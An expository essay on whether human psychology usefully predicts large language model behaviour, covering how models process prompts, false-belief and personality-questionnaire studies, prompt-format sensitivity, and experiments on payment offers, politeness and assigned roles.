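# Is It Justified to Apply Human Psychology to Large Language Models?

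## How a language model takes in a prompt, and which tools of psychology are in question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Because a person could plausibly have written their answers, people have begun to apply psychology to the models. Some people who write instructions for a model consider how a new colleague would interpret them. Some researchers give models tests that developmental psychologists designed for children, while others give them personality questionnaires and report their neuroticism scores.

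All of these belong to the psychological frame, in which we predict a model's output by asking what a person would understand, believe, want or feel in its place. In the rival programming frame, we treat the text given to a model as commands with fixed effects, like lines of code. To judge between them, we need to know something about how a model gets from a request to an answer. We also need to specify which part of psychology is at issue, because a questionnaire and a guess about how an instruction will come across rest on quite different evidence.

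### One prompt, step by step

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. The model continued with "Austin".

A network can only do arithmetic, so software first turns the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Modern tokenizers work with frequent fragments (*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, 2025), so a common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. The sentence about Dallas becomes a list of roughly ten numbers.

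The network then transforms that list using its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward (billions of them, in a large model). The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They pass through many layers of two kinds. Attention layers move information between token positions, so the computation at "is" can draw on "Dallas" several words back. The other layers process each position separately.

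What happens in those layers is mostly unknown, but Lindsey and colleagues got a partial view in this case. They tested whether the model had memorised a similar sentence or had first worked out the state and then its capital. They found a group of activations that corresponded to "Texas" and replaced it with the group for "California", taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". This suggests that the model reached its answer at least partly by identifying the state first, though the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside that step. They located these groups using a simplified stand-in for the real network and made the swap in the real one. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, including the Dallas one.

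At the end of the last layer the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With the scores written as *z* and a setting called the temperature written as *T*, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose, for example, that only three tokens were possible, with scores of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 2 for "Dallas". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they are about 63, 23 and 14 per cent. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, which is why, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) notes, it makes the output more varied.

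Software now draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the lengthened text back into the network for the next prediction. The loop runs until it draws a special token that means "stop". The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token given the prompt, times that of its second token given the prompt and the first, and so on. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that, as a result, two calls with the same prompt can return different answers. A psychological claim about a model therefore has to be about the distribution of its answers, since one striking reply is only a single draw from it.

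### Context, weights and training

A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment, which consists of the prompt and everything written since. In a long chat, it includes the earlier turns, up to a maximum length that varies by model. It usually also includes a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and comes before anything the user types. The network processes both the system prompt and the user's text as tokens in one context. Anthropic's prompt-writing guide, *Prompting best practices*, gives a one-line example of a system prompt: "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." The user's question about sorting a list comes after it.

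None of this alters the weights, which stay the same while people use the model, however long the conversation runs. A model can still pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes as learning from context without any update to the weights. So the context is how an unmodified model carries anything from the start of a conversation to its end. Persistence, the carrying of a state or trait from one moment, conversation or model version to the next, therefore has a different basis in a model than in a person, whose brain changes during the day.

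The weights get their values earlier, in training. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as news articles, code and forum conversations continue. A model with only this training is called a base model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine and points out that it can already serve as a crude assistant. To use it this way, a person writes a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, puts the request in the user's turn, and lets the model fill in the assistant's turn.

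Post-training is further training that makes the model behave more dependably as an assistant, by promoting knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones. Anthropic describes this as mostly refining a persona, a character the network had already learned to write as, but is unsure how complete that description is. Nearly everyone who uses a chat product is talking to a model that has been through both stages. Researchers also test base models, which have not been post-trained, and results from one kind of model may not hold for the other.

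### Three practices that go by the name of psychology

The most common and most modest practice is to predict how a model will interpret a text by asking how a person would. Anthropic's guide for prompt writers recommends thinking of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who does not know how the company works. It also suggests showing a prompt to a colleague with little background on the task, on the grounds that if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. To keep ellipses out of an answer, the guide compares a bare order never to use them with an explanation that the answer will be read aloud by a text-to-speech engine that cannot pronounce them. It rates the explanation as more effective and adds that Claude can generalise from it. This would not surprise a manager, but it would seem odd to a programmer, because adding a reason to a command does not change what the command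 does. However, the guide is a manufacturer's advice, and it gives no figures comparing the two prompts.

Researchers who run controlled experiments vary one feature of a text, hold the rest constant and measure what changes in the output. Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "machine psychology" for studying models through behavioural experiments like this, modelled on those that psychologists run with people. One example is the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran it on 41 models with downloadable weights. In each short passage, John puts an object in one place, such as a box, and a second character moves it to another, such as a basket, while John is either present or away. The passage then stops partway through a sentence about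 where John believes the object is.

The researchers did not need the models to write anything. They read off the probabilities of the two candidate tokens and computed

$$\log P(\text{box}) - \log P(\text{basket})$$

which is positive when the model favours the box. A reader who follows the story should favour the box if John was away and the basket if he saw the move. There were 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions also varied which location came first in the passage and which came last, so that a model could not succeed just by repeating the most recent place name.

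In 14 of the 41 models, about 34 per cent, John's presence or absence shifted the probabilities reliably and in the right direction. The models got 56.4 per cent of the passages right on average, and the best got 74.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human participants got about 82.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Most of the models are small by the standards of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading systems can do, though the design is still useful for testing those systems.

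The boldest practice is to give a model a test that psychologists built to measure a person's traits, moods or disorders, and to read the score as a fact about the model. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) examined what such scores consist of. They gave 56 post-trained models a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits, one item at a time, each in a fresh context. Such inventories mix statements that point in opposite directions. For example, someone high in neuroticism should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

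Among 20,993 human respondents, those who agreed more with the worried statements agreed less with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82). Models that agreed more with the worried statements tended to agree more with the calm ones too (+0.68). The models' answers depended more on a preference for one end of the scale than on the content of the statements. Five of the models returned the same number for every statement. Across all five traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. The more capable models showed less of this bias, but still more than the average person.

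Some researchers give questionnaires to models without claiming to have found a trait. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), despite its title, defines "personality" as a pattern of questionnaire responses and disclaims any inference about lasting characteristics. That definition is defensible, but it rules out most of the uses a reader would have for a personality score.

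### The two sides

The case for applying psychology to language models starts with their training on human writing, which no one can predict well without some understanding of what the people in it know and want. Anthropic argues, for example, that a system has to produce characters with complex psychologies to continue stories accurately. There is also evidence that models respond to a text's meaning as well as its surface. When researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California inside a model, its answer changed to California's capital. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work in which models, like people, reasoned more accurately about familiar and believable situations than about abstract ones. They also cite work in which sentences that mislead human readers on a first pass had a similar effect on models. If meaning affects a model's output in ways that resemble its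 effect on readers, psychological research on readers is a sensible source of predictions about the model.

Much of psychology, however, studies things that last. A mood can last an afternoon and a trait shows up over years, and a test for either assumes that the mood or trait exists. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies a strict standard, on which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. This is reasonable to assume for anxiety in a person, but not in a "disembodied statistical model". The paper calls measuring human self-discipline in such a model a "category error", but accepts the search for computational patterns analogous to conscientiousness. Hagendorff and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about experiments on models, are also wary here, and advise treating a self-report score as a property of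 a model under a particular system prompt. Even ordinary talk of beliefs and desires assumes some stability. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) examines whether the outputs of language models are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. It finds their behaviour in games suggestive but the data inconclusive.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Predicting how a model will interpret the sentence about the text-to-speech engine doesn't require any state that lasts beyond the context, but a depression inventory requires much more. The objection about lasting states therefore applies mainly to tests of traits and moods. It has little force against an experiment like the one about John and the box, as long as the conclusion stays close to the behaviour that the researchers measured.

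### Prediction and consciousness

Treating a model as a reader can be useful even if the model has no conscious experience. In the ellipsis case, a developer could run each version of the instruction two hundred times and count the answers that contain an ellipsis. If the version with the reason works better, the prediction based on the analogy with a human employee was correct, and the developer can rely on the analogy for similar prompts. The count would be the same whether or not the model is conscious, so it is not evidence either way. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* takes a pragmatist view and applies it to people as well. On this view, humans attribute unobservable mental states to one another because doing so simplifies very complex processes and lets them predict behaviour. One may accept this explanation of why the habit is useful and still think that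 consciousness is a further fact.

Researchers who study the inside of the networks face the same gap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a model's internal representations to the brain activity that scientists call "consciously accessible", such as a plan that a person can describe and reason with. The underlying study, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports a set of representations in a model's middle layers that the model can put into words. Other laboratories can test this claim about function. In a separate commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the question that the functional claim leaves open.

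## Why a prompt is read rather than executed

A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The programming language defines what each statement does, so `print("cat")` displays "cat" no matter who wrote it or why. If the programmer leaves out the closing bracket, the compiler stops with an error. It discards any comment she adds to explain why she wants the word there, because comments are for human readers.

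A language model differs from a program interpreter in nearly every way. A missing bracket in a prompt rarely matters, but a comment can matter a good deal if Anthropic is right that it helps to explain that a speech engine will read the answer aloud. No manual defines what the word "please" does. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on what kind of text the prompt appears to be and what tends to follow in such text.

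### Estimating what kind of text this is

Take the line "Please write me a poem about cats". It could be a message from someone who wants a poem. It could also be an entry in a data file, say a list of sample requests for testing a chatbot, in which case the next thing is probably a closing quotation mark. If *s* stands for a possible situation of this sort, the probability of an answer is

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} p(\text{answer} \mid s, \text{prompt}) \times p(s \mid \text{prompt})$$

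The last term is the probability that the text comes from situation *s*, given the words of the prompt. The term before it is the probability of the answer if *s* is the situation. The prompt appears in that term too, because even in a genuine request the words determine that the poem should be about cats. The sum combines the contributions of all the situations.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the bare line is a request with probability 0.2 and part of a data file with probability 0.8. A poem follows in 95 per cent of requests and 2 per cent of data files. Then the probability of a poem is

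$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

A chat product never sends the bare line. Its software wraps the user's words in formatting, with one marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. Suppose this raises the probability of a request to 0.99. The probability of a poem becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.94$$

The instruction and the chance of a poem within each situation are the same in both cases; only the probabilities of the situations have changed. In these figures, the odds that the instruction is a request rise from 1:4 to 99:1, a factor of about 400. By Bayes' rule, that is the right adjustment if the markers are about 400 times as likely to appear with a genuine request as with the same line in a data file.

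When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about cats without chat formatting, the model closed the quotation mark and continued with several lines of technical metadata, including a version number for the programming language Python. The output was a plausible continuation of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and text. This is only one published completion, so it doesn't show how often the model would have written a poem instead. But it shows that a fully post-trained model can fail to treat a plain English request as a request.

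Even the chat markers are only evidence that the text is a conversation. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was "{prompt}", and the model replied with a long piece of a Python script. Programmers use a word in curly brackets to mark a slot that the program will fill in later. Scripts that call a chat model have such a slot where the user's message goes, so the markers around this message could have belonged to a script as well as to a conversation.

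The formula is the law of total probability, which holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so it proves nothing about psychology. The network need not calculate the sum explicitly. Anthropic describes a view in which a pre-trained model implicitly holds a distribution over hypotheses about where a text comes from, such as what sort of author wrote it. We do not yet know whether the situations that best predict a model's output are ones a human reader would also recognise. If they are, asking how a person would take a prompt is a good way to predict the model's answer.

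### The argument from prediction

What people write depends on their purpose and on who they think will read it. A model that predicts human writing well has to infer both from the words so far. So a cue that would change a reader's idea of what the writer is doing should also change what the model produces.

The claim about human writing covers less of the training data than one might think, though few people would dispute the claim itself. For example, software generates the metadata in a notebook file, and what comes next depends on the file format. A model trained on such files learns to recognise some situations that involve no psychology, and the completion of the cat-poem line came from one of these situations.

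The claim about prediction is harder to assess. Anthropic illustrates it with a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Anthropic argues that completing the story requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and of what the implied author is doing. "Requires" may be too strong, since rivals in fiction undermine each other often enough that a system might reach this ending from the pattern alone. The false-belief experiment by Trott and colleagues is also a reason for caution, because most of their models had learned to predict text without responding reliably to what John had seen. But the larger models did better, as one would expect if better prediction involves more inference about what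 people believe. It is more plausible that a model has to capture more of the writer's situation as its predictions improve.

Researchers can test the conclusion by changing what a text implies without changing its facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) comes close to doing this. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong, then used a separate model to rewrite each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the core conflict. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged each version, and the researchers counted how often the verdict differed from the one on the original post.

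Some edits removed a sentence, changed a detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant remark. These trivial edits altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, no more than the 8.3 per cent that changed when the models saw the same post again. Other edits kept the events but changed the narration. Retelling a post in the third person, with its author as "the main person", altered 27.3 per cent of verdicts, and keeping the first person but dropping the forum's jargon altered 21.3 per cent. Human readers also judge a quarrel differently when one of the parties is telling the story, so this is roughly the pattern the argument predicts.

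Changing a single sentence can change a model's verdict. In one post, a man describes trying to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and he ends by asking whether he was wrong. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, adding a line of self-justification like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. The effect is small, but if the models simply went along with the user, the share should have fallen. A person might well hear the sentence as defensive, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret the result that way too. However, they compared the models' verdicts with the same models' earlier verdicts, not with people's reactions to the same edits, so the likeness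 to human readers is only a reasonable guess.

Stronger models also ignore some things that a reader would notice. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro for advice on a moral dilemma. Stray remarks about the weather did not sway the models' judgements, and neither did putting new considerations in capital letters, which the researchers included as an emotional variation. A person would probably conclude from the capitals that the writer was upset, but capitals add nothing to the merits of a case, so the models were arguably right to ignore them. A cue that changes a reader's impression of the writer will therefore not change every kind of output. Experiments on politeness, threats and assigned roles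 test such cues more directly.

### What practitioners advise, and where prompts resemble code

People who write prompts professionally mostly recommend treating the model as a reader. *Anthropic experts share top tips for effective AI prompting*, from the technology news site The Decoder, summarises a 2024 video discussion among several of Anthropic's prompt specialists. One of them, Zack Witten, called talking to a model "very similar to talking to a person", in that both need clear instructions and all the relevant information. The group advised against simplifying things for the model. They suggested that if a task depends on a research paper, it can be better to supply the paper than to cram its contents into the prompt. They recommended examples for business uses, where the format of the answer matters, but fewer in research, where examples can narrow the range of what the model writes.

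This advice resembles Anthropic's guide for prompt writers, and both rest on experience. The specialists had seen many prompts succeed and fail, which is some evidence, but they gave no comparison of two prompts that differed only in the recommended way. They also work for the company that trains the model, so they may know it unusually well, but they may also have picked up habits that suit Claude and do little for other systems. Their other main recommendation was to keep revising and checking the output, which someone who thought of prompts as code would also recommend.

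Parts of a prompt do behave much like code. A developer who wants to pass a model's answers to other software can supply a schema, a formal list of the fields each answer must contain. Software can enforce the schema by blocking, at every step, any token that would break it, so the answer has the right form however the model interprets the rest of the prompt. Tool calls are similar in that the model writes a function's name and the values to give it in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the function. If the name is misspelled, the call fails, as it would in any program, because the software can't use judgement to work out the intended name.

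Delimiters, the characters that separate one part of a prompt from the next, fall somewhere between being read and being executed. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models' scores on standard tests depended on which delimiter the prompt used. This resembles a rule of syntax, but nobody wrote the rule. The line break and the exclamation mark worked well across three families of models. Training models on randomly varied delimiters did not solve the problem, but naming the delimiter in the prompt raised average performance by 1.5 to 27.9 per cent. A program that splits a file at the wrong character usually produces nonsense, whereas these models lost some accuracy and regained part of it when the layout was explained, as a person puzzled by a badly formatted page might.

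The best-known advice in favour of treating prompting as programming comes from Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic who has worked on Claude's character. In a December 2024 post, which the blogger Simon Willison reproduces, she wrote that the "boring yet crucial secret" of good system prompts is test-driven development, the software practice of writing tests before code. In her version, the developer collects messages to which the model responds badly, finds a system prompt that fixes the responses, looks for messages that the new prompt handles badly, and revises it. The developer then adds to the test set and repeats the process.

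Askell's method comes from programming, but prompt writers need to test for a different reason. A programmer can look up what a statement does, so she tests her code mainly to catch her own mistakes. A prompt writer can find out what a sentence does to a particular model only by testing it. The method doesn't specify how to come up with prompts to test, and imagining a human reader may still be the quickest way to do that.

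### When "Case 1" becomes "(A)"

The most serious objection to this is that models also respond to changes that mean nothing to a reader. A person choosing between two outcomes doesn't normally change her mind because someone has relabelled them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested whether the same is true of models, using dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Each prompt described two outcomes, such as the deaths of three elderly pedestrians and the deaths of three passengers, and asked for a choice between "Case 1" and "Case 2".

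When the researchers changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the choice changed in 53 per cent of dilemmas for Llama 2 7B, 38 per cent for Mistral 7B, 36 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 20 per cent for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing at random would change the choice about half the time. Across 16 versions of the prompt, even the largest model made the same choice throughout in fewer than 13 per cent of dilemmas. Under the new labels, nearly all of Llama 2's usable answers were "(B)", whichever option had that label.

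Such habits can look like values. Takemoto had earlier used the same kind of dilemma to test which lives various models preferred to save. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's scenarios presented sparing men as "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that merely tended to choose the label "Case 1" would appear to favour men. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls such findings "measurement phantoms".

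The four models in that experiment are old, and three of them are small. Newer models are steadier but still have the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a second experiment in which they kept the posts the same and varied only the set-up. When they moved their instructions, word for word, from the user's message into the system prompt, 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the unedited posts changed. The figure was 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1's verdicts changed only 3.9 per cent of the time when the prompt stayed the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer were not much better, with an overall rate of 19.4 per cent.

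Tennant and colleagues tested four models, three of them from 2026. The models changed their judgement in 13 to 22 per cent of cases when the arguments for and against an action swapped places, and in 10 to 24 per cent when the user spread the same arguments over two messages. Because of the experiment's cost, the researchers used only one random seed per model, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero.

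*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more extreme case, on legal questions with definite answers. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7 per cent of the questions in one set when the prompt included a few worked examples. With a simpler prompt it answered "yes" to 45.5 per cent, close to the true share of about half, and got 143 of 154 questions right. So the model could do the task, but the longer prompt prevented it from doing so. A trainee lawyer would expect worked examples to help. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, concludes that sensitivity to prompts has changed form but not disappeared. Later models depend less on carefully built examples, but they can still be sensitive to phrasing, the way a task is split into turns, the requested output format and the available tools.

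### What a defender can reply

One reply is that researchers have exaggerated the effect by scoring answers too rigidly. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 prompt templates. Common scoring methods look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the listed options, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. Under this scoring, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model on one set of science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. It fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

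This large drop should make us suspicious of many older claims that models are fragile. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers. For 27 per cent of the questions, and 48 per cent of the hardest science questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct. The reply also doesn't help much with moral dilemmas, because Oh and Demberg threw out unusable answers and counted only clear switches from one option to the other.

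A better reply is that format mostly changes verdicts in close cases. In the Reddit study, edits most often changed a model's verdict on posts where it already varied from run to run. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the most easily changed. Oh and Demberg found that models did well across all the prompt versions when one outcome killed people and the other spared them. People also waver over close cases, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) starts from the observation that human moral judgement depends heavily on context. But the parallel is limited. Oh and Demberg cite survey experiments in which typing errors and scrambled letters shifted models' answers, though people are known to be robust to such changes.

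The defender can also say that format is evidence about the situation, which the formula allows for. The Reddit study has a persuasive example. When the researchers gave the models a post with no instruction to judge it, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. Many responses gave no verdict and offered sympathy and practical advice instead. A person would similarly answer one way as a juror and another as a friend. Perhaps "(A)" and "(B)" have a similar effect, because they make a prompt look like an exam paper.

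This reply is reasonable, but it can explain too much, because one can imagine a situation to fit any change in output. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning and then began its answer with "No". Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may treat simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic as trick questions. They could be right, but models also seem to lean towards "no" more generally, as *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes in its report on a study of moral dilemmas. A bias towards that one word would explain the arithmetic case equally well.

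An explanation based on what a reader would infer is useful only if it predicts the direction of a change before anyone runs the test. It could have predicted the contrast between juror and friend, since most people would have guessed that an unprompted reply would be gentler, but not Llama 2's preference for "(B)" or GPT-5.4's collapse into "yes" when it had examples to follow. Anyone who wants to attribute a change in output to a change in meaning has to rule out these biases first. Psychologists have long done something similar with people by varying the order of the options so that a preference for the last one cancels out. Oh and Demberg recommend the same precaution for models. Another precaution, from the Reddit study, is to rerun the unchanged prompt and see how often the answer changes anyway.

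## Does wording that moves people also move models?

People tend to work harder for a bonus and less willingly for someone who insults them. If imagining how a human reader would respond is a good way to predict a model's output, bonuses and insults in prompts may affect its answers too. In 2023, a technique called EmotionPrompt made this idea popular. It added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary questions to try to improve the answers.

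A sentence like that could lead a human reader to infer that mistakes would have serious consequences and that the writer wants a careful answer. It could also make her feel sorry for the writer or worry about letting him down. The inference depends on what the text means, taken broadly to include who is writing and what sort of answer would suit him, while the sympathy and worry depend on the reader's own needs and feelings.

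The argument from prediction gives a fairly direct reason to expect models to respond to meaning, but a weaker reason to expect them to respond as if they had needs. Human writing is full of people who try harder when money is at stake, so a model might imitate them, but it might equally treat an offer of money as irrelevant to an arithmetic problem. We can't tell which happens from the EmotionPrompt sentence, because it combines information with an emotional appeal. An offer of payment is a clearer test because it contains almost no information about the task.

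### Offers of payment

Offering models tips became popular after a social media post suggested that it produced better responses. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, starting in December 2023, with lines that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to an offer of $1,000 for a perfect response. Developers replaced those models long ago, and a preregistered experiment from May 2026 is a much better guide.

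*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included counting the zeros in a large table and decoding a string with a key. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt stated that there was no pay, and another promised $0.50 for every correct answer. Money has a strong effect on people in such experiments, so we might naively expect the offer to raise the models' accuracy.

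The models got 68.1 per cent of answers right without pay and 68.6 per cent with it. Each figure averages 3,680 answers, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the difference is about two percentage points. The models had room to improve on some tasks. Under the neutral prompt, they got every addition right but solved only 25 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles and counted the zeros correctly only 27 per cent of the time. Payment usually changed a model's score on a task by no more than two answers in 20, and not consistently up or down.

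Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model has no effort to adjust, because its architecture fixes the computation for each query. That claim is too strong, since many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain takes more computation. However, the experiment capped each response at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which may have left little room for extra work.

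A defender of the psychological frame could also object that the offer was not credible, since a person who knew she could never collect the money would ignore it too. The researchers partly addressed this with two prompts that described the model as a human participant in an academic experiment, one with pay and one without. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent with both. Someone could have predicted this result by asking what the offer adds to a reader's understanding of a Sudoku puzzle, but not by imagining a hired worker. The experiment included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is also the most recent evidence on any of these appeals.

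### Politeness, and why averages hide so much

Most people would expect a rude request to get a worse response than a polite one. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now superseded. They used 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times under each prompt.

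On average, courtesy made little or no difference. The researchers counted how many questions a model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. GPT-4o's scores with the two prompts differed by at most four percentage points on each standard, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" on the 51-run standard, but its scores with the two prompts were within two points of each other on the stricter standards.

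On some single questions, however, the opening made a large difference. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one opening than with the other, and on another question the difference was 63 points in the opposite direction. Meincke and colleagues picked these as the largest of 198 differences and did not correct for that selection. But with 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most about seven points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for gaps this large.

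A small invented example shows how both results can be true. The figures are the percentage of runs in which a model answers correctly.

| Question | "Please" | "I order you" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| B | 30 | 90 | +60 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 0 |

The likely reason is that a model at a temperature of zero, as in the Wharton experiment, picks the option with the highest score. Any change to the opening words shifts all the scores slightly, which can turn a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong if the two options are nearly tied, but makes no difference if one is far ahead. If the shifts are unrelated to which option is correct, they will help on some questions, hurt on others and roughly cancel out.

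If courtesy worked psychologically, by making a model try harder, most of the changes would go in the same direction. Changes that cancel out look more like the effect of replacing "Case 1" with "(A)", which also altered individual answers but gives a reader no reason to change her mind.

Cancelling also makes small experiments unreliable. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and put them to GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 80.8 per cent with very polite prompts to 84.8 per cent with very rude ones, the reverse of what the human analogy predicts. But on 50 questions, a four-point gap amounts to two correct answers. Four questions that each improved by 50 points with rude prompts would produce it, and the Wharton results suggest that changes of that size happen. Repeating the same 50 questions many times would not help, because a different 50 might favour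 polite prompts. The result is weak evidence that insults improve answers, though it is also some evidence that they don't do much harm.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026), the largest study in favour of politeness, measured the quality of responses rather than their accuracy. It collected 22,500 responses to prompts in three languages and at five levels of politeness, then scored each response on eight factors, such as clarity, depth, readability and toxicity. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 per cent and impolite ones lowered it, though the effects varied between languages and models. Some of this may be tone-matching. People often reply curtly to curt messages, and a model that continues the pattern would lose marks for depth or toxicity without getting any fact wrong. The model would be responding to the kind of conversation the prompt appears to open, which does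 not require it to take offence.

### Expert roles and psychological descriptions

Guides to prompt writing have recommended since 2023 that a prompt open with a role, such as "You are an expert programmer". A manager would not expect calling an employee an expert to improve their work, since the employee learns nothing from it. The formula for combining situations gives a better reason to expect an effect on a model. Experts write more accurate text than novices, so a cue that makes an expert author more probable should also make accurate text more probable. The cue should matter most for a base model, which could be continuing a document by anyone, and least for a model already post-trained to write as a knowledgeable assistant.

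The available tests on post-trained models fit that expectation but are limited. The standard prompt in the Wharton experiment described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", and *Prompting Science Report 1* reports in a footnote no evidence that removing this line noticeably affected average performance. The human-participant role used by Belotti and colleagues made no difference either. It could have lowered the scores, since a typical participant makes arithmetic slips that these models don't, but every prompt in that experiment also asked for maximum accuracy, which may have outweighed the role. Neither test covered the most common form of the advice, which is to assign a relevant specialism, such as a physicist for physics questions.

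A more detailed role describes a whole personality. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) drew six profiles from Reddit posts. One, "Distressed-Vulnerable", is anxious and unsure of its competence, and another, "Driven-Assertive", is calm and ambitious. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, all since superseded, answered 127 questions under each profile and again with no profile, giving 2,667 responses. The questions asked for opinions on public affairs and on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend who cheated in an exam. The researchers conclude that adding a profile changed the models' answers, but that it made little difference which profile was used.

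The experiment doesn't show whether a model would reassure an anxious user, because the prompts told the model to be the person described. The paper nonetheless presents the result as a finding about how models treat different users.

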